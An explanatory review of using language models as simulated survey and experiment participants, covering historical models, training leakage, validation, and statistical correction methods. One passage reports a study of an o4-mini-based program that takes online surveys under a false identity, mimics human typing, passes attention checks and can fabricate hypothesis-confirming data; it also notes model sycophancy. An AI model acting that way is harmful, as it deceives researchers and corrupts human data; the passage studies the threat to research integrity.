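Each prompt first described the speaker as either "a strong conservative and a lifelong Republican" or the liberal equivalent. It then introduced the pandemic in a sentence, named one of 49 issues, such as mask mandates, and ended with words like "I believe this is a". GPT-3 completed each of 358 prompts 500 times, for 179,000 replies. An embedding model scored whether each reply was closer in meaning to phrases like "good idea" or to phrases like "bad idea". Kozlowski and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the simulated liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction as those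 in surveys from the pandemic.

The direction of the gap between liberals and conservatives was right in 84% of cases. The simulated liberals were more willing to get vaccinated and more favorable to mask mandates and to closing businesses. The opposite pattern was plausible, since Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, and psychologists have linked conservatism to fear of contamination. But the 49 issues aren't independent tests, because a model that associates liberals with trust in health agencies will get many of them right. The score also ignores the size of the gaps.

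The researchers may have introduced some hindsight. GPT-3 had no information about the pandemic, but Kozlowski and colleagues wrote the questions after they knew which issues had divided Americans. The prompts also described COVID-19 as "one of the biggest political issues". A pollster in 2019 wouldn't have known to ask about masks in schools, or that a virus would become a partisan issue.

GPT-3 got some issues backwards. The conservatives it simulated were more likely than the liberals to favor requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in bars. They were also more likely to call the virus dangerous, often on the grounds that it was a foreign weapon. Kozlowski and colleagues say these may be plain errors, or may be points where history took a turn that earlier politics didn't predict. The second reading is risky because, if correct predictions are taken to show that events were predictable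 and wrong ones that they were surprising, no result can count against the simulation.

### The problem of hindsight

Kozlowski and colleagues could rely on GPT-3's lack of training data about the pandemic, but a current model's training data covers the pandemic and the periods before it. Suppose a researcher prompts a current model to answer as a London shopkeeper in July 1914 and asks whether a European war would be over by Christmas. The training data includes thousands of books about how long the war lasted. Telling the model to ignore them doesn't remove their influence on its probabilities, and the researcher can't tell whether a pessimistic answer reflects opinion in 1914 or later knowledge.

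Hindsight also affects a model's values. *TimeCapsule* (2026) argues that current models imitate nineteenth-century diction while keeping modern scientific, political and ethical ideas. Models can get the diction wrong too. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that showing a model examples of period prose didn't make its output match the period's style. Further training on such prose produced text that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from genuine period prose.

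### Models trained only on old text

A more drastic remedy is to train a model from scratch on text published before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published between 1700 and 1913. Ranke-4B is a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does the same for classical Chinese.

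The builders have to remove later material, such as a modern introduction to a Victorian novel or a book with the wrong date in the catalog. To check for leaks, they measure how well the model predicts text from before and after its cutoff. Its predictions should get worse after the cutoff because it has no information about what happened then. Luo and colleagues measured this in bits per byte, where lower is better.

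| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 40% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 30% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 42% |

The increases suggest that the cutoffs mostly work. But later material may be harder for any model to predict, so researchers also need a modern model for comparison. A few leaked documents about the First World War would barely change the average, but they could change a simulated Londoner's answers about the war.

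A cutoff also does not exclude older opinions. TypewriterLM's training text covers more than two centuries, so a simulated person of 1913 may express views that were common in 1750. Post-training can then reintroduce modern assumptions by tuning the model to answer modern questions.

### How well do these models represent their period?

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested period-limited and modern models on 866 questions drawn from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. One question asks how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the model has to answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians themselves had led the way. Giving Macaulay most of the credit would suit a British report of 1882, so a model needs more than a vaguely old-fashioned reply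 to answer correctly.

The table shows scores out of 100 when the models wrote their own answers. The last column shows how many years too modern the answers' style was on average, according to a program trained to date texts.

| Model | Writing as a particular person or group | Knowledge and reasoning | Years too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, tuned for instructions | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 |
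| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 |

On the writing questions, the scoring is set so that genuine period answers average 90, and GPT-6 Astra still fell well short of that. Claude models judged the answers, though six human judges' rankings broadly supported the scores. Underwood and colleagues found that recent models exaggerate whatever differs most from modern norms. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and women become implausibly pious. Simulations of social groups show the same kind of caricature.

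The order reversed when the researchers measured how much probability each open model gave to the real historical answer and to wrong alternatives. On the writing questions, the base version of Talkie-1930 gave the real answer the highest probability 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for a model of the same size trained on web text. These probabilities matter for silicon samples, which depend on how often a model gives each answer. GPT-6 Astra can write a convincing reply from 1884, but that doesn't show that 100 of its replies would divide as people did in 1884. Underwood and colleagues concluded that no model's probabilities were yet reliable enough for this kind of research.

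### Whose writing survives

Even a perfect model of old text would describe only the people who wrote it. Suppose that in one county in 1850, 20% of adults left letters, books or newspaper articles, and 70% of them wanted a new railway. Among the other 80%, who left no writing, only 30% wanted it. True support was 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%, but a model trained on the surviving text would estimate it at 70%.

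Argyle and colleagues corrected GPT-3's mix of people by weighting personas to match a real population. Weighting doesn't work here because the model has no text to learn from about how the other 80% thought. Varnum suggests adjusting the answers using what psychologists know about social class today. If poorer people today were 10 points less favorable to railways, the estimate would become 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 60% = 62%, which is closer but still far off. The adjustment also assumes that class shaped opinion in 1850 as it does now, which is part of what a historian would want to find out.

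Each later step can add to the bias. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists several sources: which papers archives kept, which ones libraries digitized, and the errors scanning software makes when it turns old pages into text. For example, the software may read the long "s" in early books as an "f", and older spelling also varied. Such errors leave less usable text for the periods that already have the least.

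For these reasons, Poibeau (2026) argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* that such models capture the structure of surviving archives rather than past minds. He separates claims about texts, about how people discussed a subject, and about what a population believed, each of which needs more evidence than the one before. Underwood and colleagues suggest a use that avoids claims about populations. A researcher could measure the probability a model assigns to advice from a 1910 conduct book in different decades, countries and kinds of writing. The result would show how writers treated manners.

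### Partial checks

Early polls offer the most direct test of a claim about a population. A researcher could take a model whose training text ends in the 1930s or 1940s, ask it the questions pollsters were asking then, and compare the answers. But early pollsters tended to miss poor people, women and Black Southerners, whose views are also scarce in print, so a match could mean that the poll and the model share a bias.

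Election results go back further than opinion polls. A model with a cutoff of 1840 could forecast the British election of 1841, and researchers could check the forecast against the official results. This would test the model only on voters, though, and most men and all women could not vote. Diaries and letters kept out of the training text can show whether a model captures private opinion as well as published opinion. Trial records include the words of people who couldn't write, although a clerk chose how to record them.

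Researchers can check simulated behavior against historical records of prices and sales. If simulated households in 1850 halve their bread purchases when the price rises by a tenth, researchers can compare that drop with what shops sold in years of bad harvests. But bad harvests also cut wages and jobs, so the records don't isolate the effect of price. Researchers can use censuses to test a model's background knowledge, and *What Do Language Models Know About the Past?* examines how models represent the American labor force from 1850 to 2024. A model that is wrong about the number of farmers in 1850 is unlikely to produce a realistic sample of that year's population, but it could get the number right and still be wrong about what farmers believed.

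## How can anyone tell when a simulation can be trusted?

Researchers usually simulate participants to avoid recruiting people, but the direct way to check the simulated answers is to recruit people and compare. Once they have the human answers, they no longer need the simulated ones, but without the comparison they don't know how far off the simulation is. The problem is most severe for studies of past populations, because nobody can collect the missing data.

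Simulations used to make decisions about the future have the same problem, as Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) point out in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*. If a city simulates three evacuation plans and adopts one, it will never see how people would have behaved under the other two, so no one can check those two simulations against real behavior. For marginalized groups, Luo and colleagues argue, even the existing records are a poor standard, because past discrimination shaped them. If a law kept immigrants away from public clinics, for example, the number of clinic visits reflects the law as much as what the immigrants wanted.

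### Validate, then simulate

The usual way around the problem is to match human data in one setting and then trust the simulation in another. Hullman and colleagues call this "validate-then-simulate" and describe six kinds of evidence that researchers offer for a match.

- *Direction and significance:* the simulation finds the same effects as the human study, in the same direction.
- *Correlation and size:* treatments with larger effects on people also have larger simulated effects.
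- *Prediction and resemblance:* the model predicts answers it hasn't been shown, or readers can't tell its answers from human ones.
- *Agreement with theory:* the simulated answers follow a rule from economics or psychology, such as shoppers buying less when the price rises.
- *Expert judgment:* specialists find the results plausible, or find the model's stated reasons sensible.
- *Resemblance to the brain:* activity inside the model helps predict activity in brain scans of people, which Binz and colleagues offered as evidence for Centaur.

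A simulation can pass several of these tests and still be wrong about what the researcher wants to know. GPT-4, for example, ranked treatments well but predicted effects twice as large as the real ones. Agreement with theory is especially weak evidence, because people often depart from theory and models tend to follow it more closely. One study that Hullman and colleagues describe treated a fall in simulated demand as prices rose as support for the model. It also saw promise in the cases where demand didn't fall, because they might reveal something new about shoppers. A comparison can't test a model if either result counts in the model's favor. A model's stated reasons are no better evidence, because they can leave out details of the prompt that changed its answer.

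Accuracy in one setting can be weaker evidence of accuracy in another for a model than for a person. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, cite a model trained on records of taxi rides that predicted the next turn on routes across Manhattan very accurately. A person who could do that reliably would have to know the streets, but when researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the model's predictions, it looked nothing like Manhattan.

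Ludwig and colleagues, who are economists, identified two conditions that must hold for a researcher to substitute a model's output for a human measurement without correction. The test data must not have leaked into the model's training, and the model's errors must not distort the estimate of the particular quantity the researcher is studying. The conditions don't depend on how the model works inside, so they still apply when a new model replaces an old one.

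### Training leakage

Leakage inflates a model's score, just as seeing the questions in advance inflates a student's. Suppose a model correctly predicts 90% of experimental results that were in its training text and 60% of those that were not. A researcher tests it on 100 published experiments, 80 of which were in the training text, and it gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% right. When she applies it to her own new designs, its accuracy is 60%, because none of them were in the training text.

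The size of this bias depends on how strongly the researcher's choice of study is related to whether the model has seen it, so famous experiments are the worst choice.

Dillion and colleagues checked for leakage by testing whether a model could finish a text word for word. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each description for 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016, and it completed 344 of the descriptions exactly. It also predicted whether a bill would pass the House with 91.2% accuracy, but this is much weaker evidence of leakage. Only 7.4% of the bills passed, so always predicting failure would have been right 92.6% of the time.

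Telling the model to ignore later events hardly helped. When told to use nothing from after the bill's introduction, GPT-4o still completed 330 descriptions exactly. With financial headlines from 2019, a similar instruction raised the number of exact copies from 60 to 73 out of 10,000. In another study that Ludwig and colleagues cite, researchers gave Llama 2 transcripts of company earnings calls from late 2019 and asked it to predict risks, and it mentioned COVID-19 more than a quarter of the time.

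The completion test misses findings that a model learned from paraphrases, so researchers can also reword a study, as Schröder and colleagues did, or compare how well the model reproduces results published before and after its training cutoff. Such checks are uncommon. Hullman and colleagues report that, of 53 studies comparing models with human participants, only one compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with human predictions.

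Ludwig and colleagues prefer to prevent leakage by design. A researcher can download an open model and test it only on data that appeared after its release, or on confidential, unpublished data. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses its training data, and a company may keep tuning a model after releasing it. Sending test questions to a proprietary model could also put them into its successor's training data. These problems are awkward for researchers because large proprietary models have generally imitated people best.

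### Errors that average to zero

A model's errors can distort a study's result even if the model has never seen the study and predicts most answers well. Suppose a survey asks how many hours a month people volunteer, and half the respondents are churchgoers.

| | Real average | Simulated average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churchgoers | 12 | 14 | +2 |
| Other people | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Everyone | 10 | 10 | 0 |
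| Gap between the groups | 4 | 8 | +4 |

The model's errors average to zero, so it gets the overall average exactly right. But it doubles the gap in volunteering between churchgoers and others, from 4 hours to 8. A charity could use the simulation to estimate how much people volunteer, but it would mislead a sociologist studying how much churchgoing matters.

In a regression, the relationship is

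β(simulated) = β(human) + λ,

where β is the difference that a trait makes to the answers and λ is the difference it makes to the model's errors. Here 4 + 4 = 8. The simulated estimate is right only if λ is zero, which means that the errors must be the same, on average, with and without the trait. Simulated partisans who disagree more than real ones are a case where they aren't.

Small errors can still reverse a finding. Suppose the real averages of two groups on a 100-point scale are 50.5 and 49.5, and the model is off by at most one point on either average. The simulated gap could be anything from 3 points to −1. Ludwig and colleagues prove more generally that only a model that reproduced the human measurements exactly would be safe for every possible analysis. A researcher planning one analysis needs less than that, but she has to know how the model's errors relate to the groups she is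 comparing, and she can learn that only from human data.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, showed how much such errors can distort a statistical analysis. They studied a related use of language models, labeling documents, such as marking which social media posts contain hate speech. In a computer simulation, they ran a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value about 95% of the time, contained it about 40% of the time.

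A model that labels 90% of posts correctly can still badly misestimate the difference between two groups, because overall accuracy doesn't show where the errors fall. If 20% of one group's posts and 10% of another's contain hate speech, a model could mislabel a tenth of each group's posts and report 30% and 0%, tripling the gap from 10 to 30 percentage points. Labeling more posts would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. Simulated participants are usually less accurate than that. Even the digital twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews and surveys matched only 73% of people's answers.

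Comparing several models' answers doesn't solve the problem. When Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good or bad news, with nine prompts each, the estimated link between the labels and later stock returns varied in size and sometimes in direction. Even if the models had agreed, that would have been weak evidence that the labels were right, because models learn from overlapping text and tend to make the same mistakes.

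### When the human data are wrong

A mismatch can also come from the human benchmark. Many published findings rest on small samples, and a 2015 project that repeated well-known psychology studies failed to replicate many of them. Suppose 60 of 100 published effects are real. A simulation that predicted people perfectly would reproduce only those 60, while one that had memorized the papers would reproduce all 100 and look better. Hullman and colleagues found that few researchers who validated simulations accounted for errors in the published findings. Cui and colleagues did, by comparing how well their models matched the original studies with how well earlier human replications had matched their originals.

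Online surveys also attract people who click through for the reward without trying to answer truthfully, a problem on opt-in panels, which anyone can join. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 11,114 opt-in panelists from November 2024. It included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no, and 18% of respondents said yes to at least one. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social network that Pew had made up.

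These respondents disproportionately claimed to be under 30 or Hispanic. A simulation of young adults could therefore look inaccurate because some people recorded as young adults in the benchmark are not young or were not paying attention. Trap questions and a commercial screening service improved the data somewhat. Keeping only the people whom Pew could match to voter records slightly increased the error, because it removed mostly honest respondents.

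Only about 1% of the written answers looked AI-generated, although Mercer notes that subtler ones may have escaped detection. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program, built around OpenAI's o4-mini, that took online surveys by itself and was hard to detect. It kept to an invented identity, remembered its earlier answers, moved the mouse and made plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When a question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17.

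The program also never claimed anything impossible, such as having visited the moon. Trap questions that catch careless people would not catch it, so a researcher who used them to clean a panel could increase the share of AI answers.

AI-generated answers in a human benchmark would make simulations look more accurate than they are. Suppose real people rate a policy at 60 out of 100 on average and a model's simulated participants rate it at 40. If 16% of the panel's answers secretly come from the same model, the benchmark average is 0.84 × 60 + 0.16 × 40 = 56.8, and the simulation's error appears to be 16.8 points instead of 20. In experiments, the benchmark and the simulation might also share the same false effect. Westwood's program often guessed what a study was about, and he found that it could produce data confirming the researcher's hypothesis.

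Westwood showed that such a program can take surveys, but he acknowledges that he has no precise measure of how many already do. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than remaining in a managed panel, where companies check devices, verify identities and track behavior over time. They also object that Westwood withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. The journal *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply.

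Prolific also funded a preprint that looked for AI answers on 13 platforms, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Its detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of them, but about 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In an earlier trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood points to Prolific's financial stake and says that outsiders can't verify the result because they can't use the tool. The flagged responses were of poor quality, and chatbots given the same survey did better than people, so the 16% may have come mostly from older scripted bots rather than chatbots.

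The more common problem may be people who ask a chatbot for help. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI on open-ended questions. The journal article *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that when a chatbot shapes a person's thinking as well as the wording, the answer looks human but has the model's distortions. A tool that looks for automated survey-takers would miss such answers.

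Panels that recruit people at random are less exposed to automated answers. Pew Research Center gives each of its panelists one account and fewer than two surveys a month on average, so there is little money to be made by automating the answers. But these panels cost much more than opt-in ones, and avoiding that cost was one reason for simulating participants.

### Testing a random sample of scenarios

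Random sampling reduces the number of simulations that need checking. A researcher lists every scenario she wants to draw conclusions about, picks some at random, collects human answers for those, and measures how well the model predicts them. This gives a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on the whole list, even if it has memorized some of the scenarios. In the leakage example, suppose 10% of the listed experiments are in the training text. The model's accuracy on the list is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 60% = 63%, and its accuracy on a random sample will be close to that, because memorized experiments are about as common in the sample as in the list.

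Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, used this approach for economic games. They built simulated players using human data from a few related games, then tested them on 1,500 games randomly selected from 883,320 new ones, comparing their choices with real people's in preregistered experiments. On average, the simulated players predicted people's first moves better than game theory's equilibrium predictions, a model from behavioral economics, and the same AI without the added instructions and data. Horton advises Anthropic on economics.

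If, hypothetically, the simulated players had outperformed a rival theory in 80% of the sampled games, they would very likely outperform it in 78% to 82% of the whole set. Human data on 1,500 games would then support a conclusion about nearly 600 times as many games.

That conclusion applies only to games on the list and to people like those who played them. Most questions in social science don't come from a list that anyone could write out. A survey on free buses, for example, could mention many different costs, routes and rival policies, and word them in many ways. Even if simulated players predict better than rival theories on average, their errors may still be related to whatever a later study compares. They could predict most games well and still exaggerate the difference between two versions of one game.

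Manning and Horton also compared their simulations with the most relevant published human data. The simulations better predicted people's choices in a small set of separate new games. When a researcher can't run a new study, a simulation can be worth using if it predicts better than the closest existing study.

### Registering predictions in advance

A researcher can also publish a simulation's predictions before anyone has the human results. No model can have memorized results that don't exist yet, so this works even when a company keeps its training data secret. It also prevents researchers from trying different prompts until one matches the human results, which worried Cummins. Verasight did this with its 2026 Senate forecasts.

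Someone still has to collect the human results, and each study adds only a little to the record, as those 14 races did. The record also applies only to one model with one set of prompts, and companies change and retire models. Hullman and colleagues suggest that labs that use simulations to choose study designs should report how they used them alongside the final human results. Over time, these reports would show how far to trust a model's ranking of designs.

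The studies that people go on to run leave out dangerous and unethical experiments. A simulation's good record of predicting responses to vaccine messages and election results is therefore weak evidence that it can predict how people would behave as guards in a simulated prison.

### Are the obstacles tractable?

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that simulation has five main problems and that researchers can solve them. Two are a lack of diversity and bias against particular groups. In one of their examples, each player in a game asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives that amount, plus 20 more if the request is exactly one less than the opponent's. Models almost always asked for 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely and had a median of 17. The remedies they propose include prompts with much more detailed information about each person.

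Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to please the user, can also make simulated people too agreeable. GPT-4 was more trusting than people in trust games, and unlike people, it followed a simple instruction to trust the other player. Anthis and colleagues suggest asking a model to make predictions as an expert instead of playing a role.

The other two problems bear most directly on validation. "Alienness" means matching human answers through processes unlike a person's. On personality questionnaires, for example, models reproduced the broad patterns but did poorly on individual questions. A match produced by a different process can disappear when circumstances change. Generalization means staying accurate on populations and questions that researchers have not yet studied, which the validate-then-simulate approach assumes models can do.

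Anthis and colleagues are optimistic about simulations, noting that most studies have tried only a few of the methods that could improve accuracy. Later results partly support their optimism. Newer models did much better in Vivalt's tests, although Ziems and colleagues expect scale to help little with some psychology experiments. A more accurate model would make fewer and smaller errors, but a researcher would still need to know whether the remaining errors affected her comparison. Anthis and colleagues propose remedies for the problems of alienness and generalization that include repeated rounds of theory and evaluation, and the evaluation requires human data.

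For now, they recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies. Hullman and colleagues are more cautious even about these uses, because many effects in social science are small and a slight bias can create or hide them. In four simulated experiments they describe, the model got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects.

### When no check is possible

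None of these methods helps the city choosing among evacuation plans, because it will never have human data to compare with two of its three simulations. Luo and colleagues propose rules for how governments use such simulations. Whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and the public record should name who made each important choice and state what the model can't capture. They would keep simulations of marginalized groups out of significant policy decisions unless members of those groups helped produce the data and the developers checked the results against those members' experiences. Otherwise, they warn, an unreliable simulation may enter the official record, and later models may be calibrated against it.

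People who know a neighborhood might notice, for instance, that a simulation assumes everyone owns a car. But they may not know how they would react to an evacuation order that nobody has ever given.

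## How can simulated answers be used alongside human ones?

Researchers who can question at least some people can use a simulation without having to trust it. The crudest way to combine the two kinds of answers is to pool them, as the Public Sentiment Institute did when it added 114 AI agents to a sample of 373 people. If the agents were 10 points too favorable on a question, the combined result would be 2.3 points too favorable, and adding more agents would increase the error. Pooling also makes a poll look more precise than it is. The margin of error is 5.1 points for the 373 people, but it appears to be 4.4 if all 487 are counted as respondents.

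Researchers can use human answers to correct the simulated ones. They can also keep simulated answers out of the results and use them only to plan the human study.

### Correcting the average

Suppose the city council from the free-bus example surveys 1,000 randomly chosen residents, and 52% support free buses. A model then answers as each of those 1,000 residents, and 60% of its answers are in favor. It also answers as 50,000 other residents, whose ages, incomes and other details come from city records, and 61% of those answers are in favor. (All these numbers are invented.)

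Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method from 2023, combines the three figures:

estimate = human mean − λ × (model's mean for the people surveyed − model's mean for the large sample)

With λ at 0.5, this gives 0.52 − 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.61) = 0.525, or 52.5%.

The formula uses only the difference between the model's two figures, so the estimate doesn't move toward the model's own figure of 61%. The difference suggests that the surveyed residents are slightly less favorable than the city as a whole, perhaps because the survey happened to reach a few too many car owners. The method therefore raises the result by half a point.

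Unlike simply replacing human answers with simulated ones, this method gives a valid estimate even when the model is wrong, because the model's error is in both of its means and cancels. If the model were 30 points more favorable to buses, its figures would be 90% and 91%, and the estimate would still be 52.5%. Errors that affect only some groups also cancel on average, as long as those groups are equally common in both samples.

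The protection depends on several assumptions, which Hullman and colleagues set out.

- *Same population:* both samples must represent the same people. If the 50,000 profiles included too many young residents and the model's second figure rose to 66%, the estimate would be 55%.
- *Independent predictions:* nobody may train the model on the surveyed people's answers. A model that had memorized them would give 52% for those people and perhaps still 61% for everyone else, and the estimate would rise to 56.5%.
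- *One procedure:* the same model and prompt must produce both sets of simulated answers.

Using simulated answers alongside human ones restricts the model's training less than substitution does, which requires that there be no training leakage. The model may have been trained on a hundred articles about free buses, as long as it wasn't trained on these residents' answers.

PPI also can't correct for an unrepresentative human sample. If supporters of free buses were more willing to take the survey, the corrected estimate would have the same error as the uncorrected one. Hullman and colleagues describe a newer method, by Guerdan and colleagues, that also reweights the human sample and remains valid if either the weights or the model of people's answers is right.

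### Other ways to make the correction

Egami and colleagues, who showed that 90% accurate labels can badly distort a regression, developed a related method called design-based supervised learning. It takes the simulated mean and subtracts the model's average error on the cases that have human answers. For the buses, this gives 0.61 − (0.60 − 0.52) = 0.53, the same as PPI with λ = 1.

This method requires the researcher to know each case's chance of getting a human answer. If she collects human answers from half of the city's older residents and a tenth of the younger ones, each older resident's correction counts twice and each younger resident's ten times. She can easily set these chances when the cases are documents that she assigns to human readers, but they are harder to know in a survey because people can refuse.

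Another approach, from Ludwig and colleagues, uses the human answers to estimate how the model's error varies with people's characteristics, then subtracts the expected error from each simulated answer. If the model overstates support by 12 points among drivers and 2 points among bus riders, the researcher subtracts 12 points from the drivers' simulated support and 2 points from the bus riders'. The researcher needs enough people of each kind to estimate those errors, or the correction will be mostly noise.

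Giving the model full weight (λ = 1) can make an estimate worse. If simulated answers vary as much as human ones and have a correlation of only 0.2 with them, full weight raises the variance by 60%, so 1,000 people give only as much precision as 625 would without the model. PPI avoids this by choosing λ from the data. If the predictions are useless, λ falls to about zero and the estimate is roughly the human mean.

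### How much the simulated answers add

With the best λ, the precision of the result depends on the correlation ρ between people's real answers and the model's predictions of those same answers. For n people and a very large simulated sample,

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²).

This is the number of people the researcher would need to get the same precision without a model.

| Correlation between predicted and real answers | What 1,000 people are worth |
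|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,042 |
| 0.35 | 1,140 |
| 0.5 | 1,333 |
| 0.7 | 1,961 |
| 0.9 | 5,263 |

The formula doesn't include the model's average error, so a badly biased model can help a great deal if it ranks people well. A model that matches the national average exactly adds nothing if it can't tell one person from another. Current digital twins don't help much. In the test with 19 new studies, their typical correlation with the people they imitated was about 0.2, which gives the same benefit as recruiting 4% more people.

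Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, proposed using PPI this way in experiments and worked out how to divide a budget between people and predictions. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska's team tested the method on 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas and 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 between the simulated and human decisions. Hullman and colleagues also report that Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human responses with each of two large social surveys and gained at most 14%.

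A 13% larger sample makes the margin of error about 6% narrower. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the prices of human and simulated answers. If a human answer costs $5 and a simulated one costs a cent, 1,275 extra human answers would cost $6,375, while 110,000 simulated ones would cost $1,100. If a human answer costs $1, the two options cost nearly the same.

Hullman and colleagues think better models and estimators will increase the gains, but they expect a limit, because people often give different answers to the same question on different days. They also point out that a researcher who has collected enough human data to measure the model's bias would often be just as happy using those data alone. They see a stronger case for adding simulated answers in expensive, high-stakes research, such as trials of health interventions.

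PPI also works with predictions from any source, including an ordinary regression. Surveys usually record age, education and party, and statisticians have long used such facts to make estimates more precise. A language model is useful here only if it predicts answers better than those facts do.

### Experiments with both kinds of participants

Researchers can correct estimates of treatment effects in the same way. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) develop methods for randomized experiments in which every participant has a predicted answer but only some have a real one, and prove that these methods are unbiased even in small samples.

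A researcher can simulate the same persona both with and without the doctor's letter, whereas each person in the flu-shot experiment is in only one group. Subtracting one simulated answer from the other cancels out the persona's general attitude to vaccines. Suppose the letter raises willingness by 5 points among people, by 9 when the model answers as those people, and by 8 in the large simulated sample. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 5 − 0.5 × (9 − 8) = 4.5 points. The model's exaggeration of the effect barely changes the estimate because it is in both simulated figures.

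The guide to the free mixedsubjects software, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, gives an example with a $5,000 budget, where each person costs $5 and each prediction costs a cent. The budget covers either 1,000 people, or 970 people plus predictions for both conditions for 7,500 simulated participants. The second option is as precise as a study of about 1,900 people. But the example uses invented data, in which the predictions have correlations of about 0.64 and 0.77 with the human answers in the two conditions. With a correlation of 0.2, the formula for a mean implies that even the best split of the same budget would be only as precise as a study of about 1,020 people.

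The guide also shows that an unbiased method can give an inaccurate estimate in any one study. In its invented experiment, the true effect is 0.30. The estimate from the 200 people alone is 0.50, and the corrected estimate is 0.18. The corrected estimate is closer to the truth, but its confidence interval just includes zero, so a researcher might conclude that the treatment had no effect.

### Testing questions before a survey

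Piloting requires less of a model because people still supply all the data in the final study. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) describe running a draft questionnaire on simulated respondents hundreds of times to find ambiguous wording, or a branch that sends unemployed people to questions about their boss. They consider this much safer than filling in missing data with simulated answers, and consider replacing respondents the riskiest use.

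Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, look for misunderstandings of survey questions in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. One draft survey asked how often people had seen content made or altered with AI in the past 30 days. Personas who knew little about AI answered "rarely" because they doubted they would notice such content, while personas who knew a lot answered "often" because they thought they would notice it. The answers therefore depended on the ability to detect AI content as well as on exposure to it. A revised version asked how often people had come across content they *believed* was made with AI.

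Simulated answers can help researchers find ambiguous questions even if the answers are inaccurate. If 50 personas interpret a question in several incompatible ways, the question probably needs rewriting. A model may invent a reading that no person would share, but the researcher can easily reject it.

The method produced more criticisms that were both new and good than did a human pilot or an AI that critiqued the design without simulating anyone. Twelve experienced researchers tried it on their own studies and found it useful, and it often raised problems that they otherwise found only in separate human pilots or interviews. These results are judgments about the criticisms and don't establish that the revised questions measure anything better.

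Survey designers also have to choose which questions to include. Good questions separate the groups a researcher cares about and don't get the same answer from nearly everyone. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered test of whether simulation can help with this choice, using an annual survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county.

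The researchers built a simulated respondent for each of the 1,271 people who took the 2025 survey, using that person's demographics and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were new in 2026. They registered the predictions in July 2026, before anyone had asked the public those questions, and 1,161 people then answered them.

The table shows how well the predictions ranked the 22 questions on each property, as a rank correlation. For comparison, the last column gives the correlation between the rankings from two random halves of the human sample.

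| Questions ranked by | GPT-4.1 and people | Two halves of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Gap between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and white residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gap between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| How much answers vary | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Two statistical baselines built from the 2025 answers scored only 0.22 and 0.19 on the average answers, so the model added something beyond the old data. It nearly matched the human ceiling for the gap between city and county. Its failure on ideology is not very informative, because conservatives and liberals hardly differed on these questions, which were mostly about everyday matters such as neighborhood businesses and open windows.

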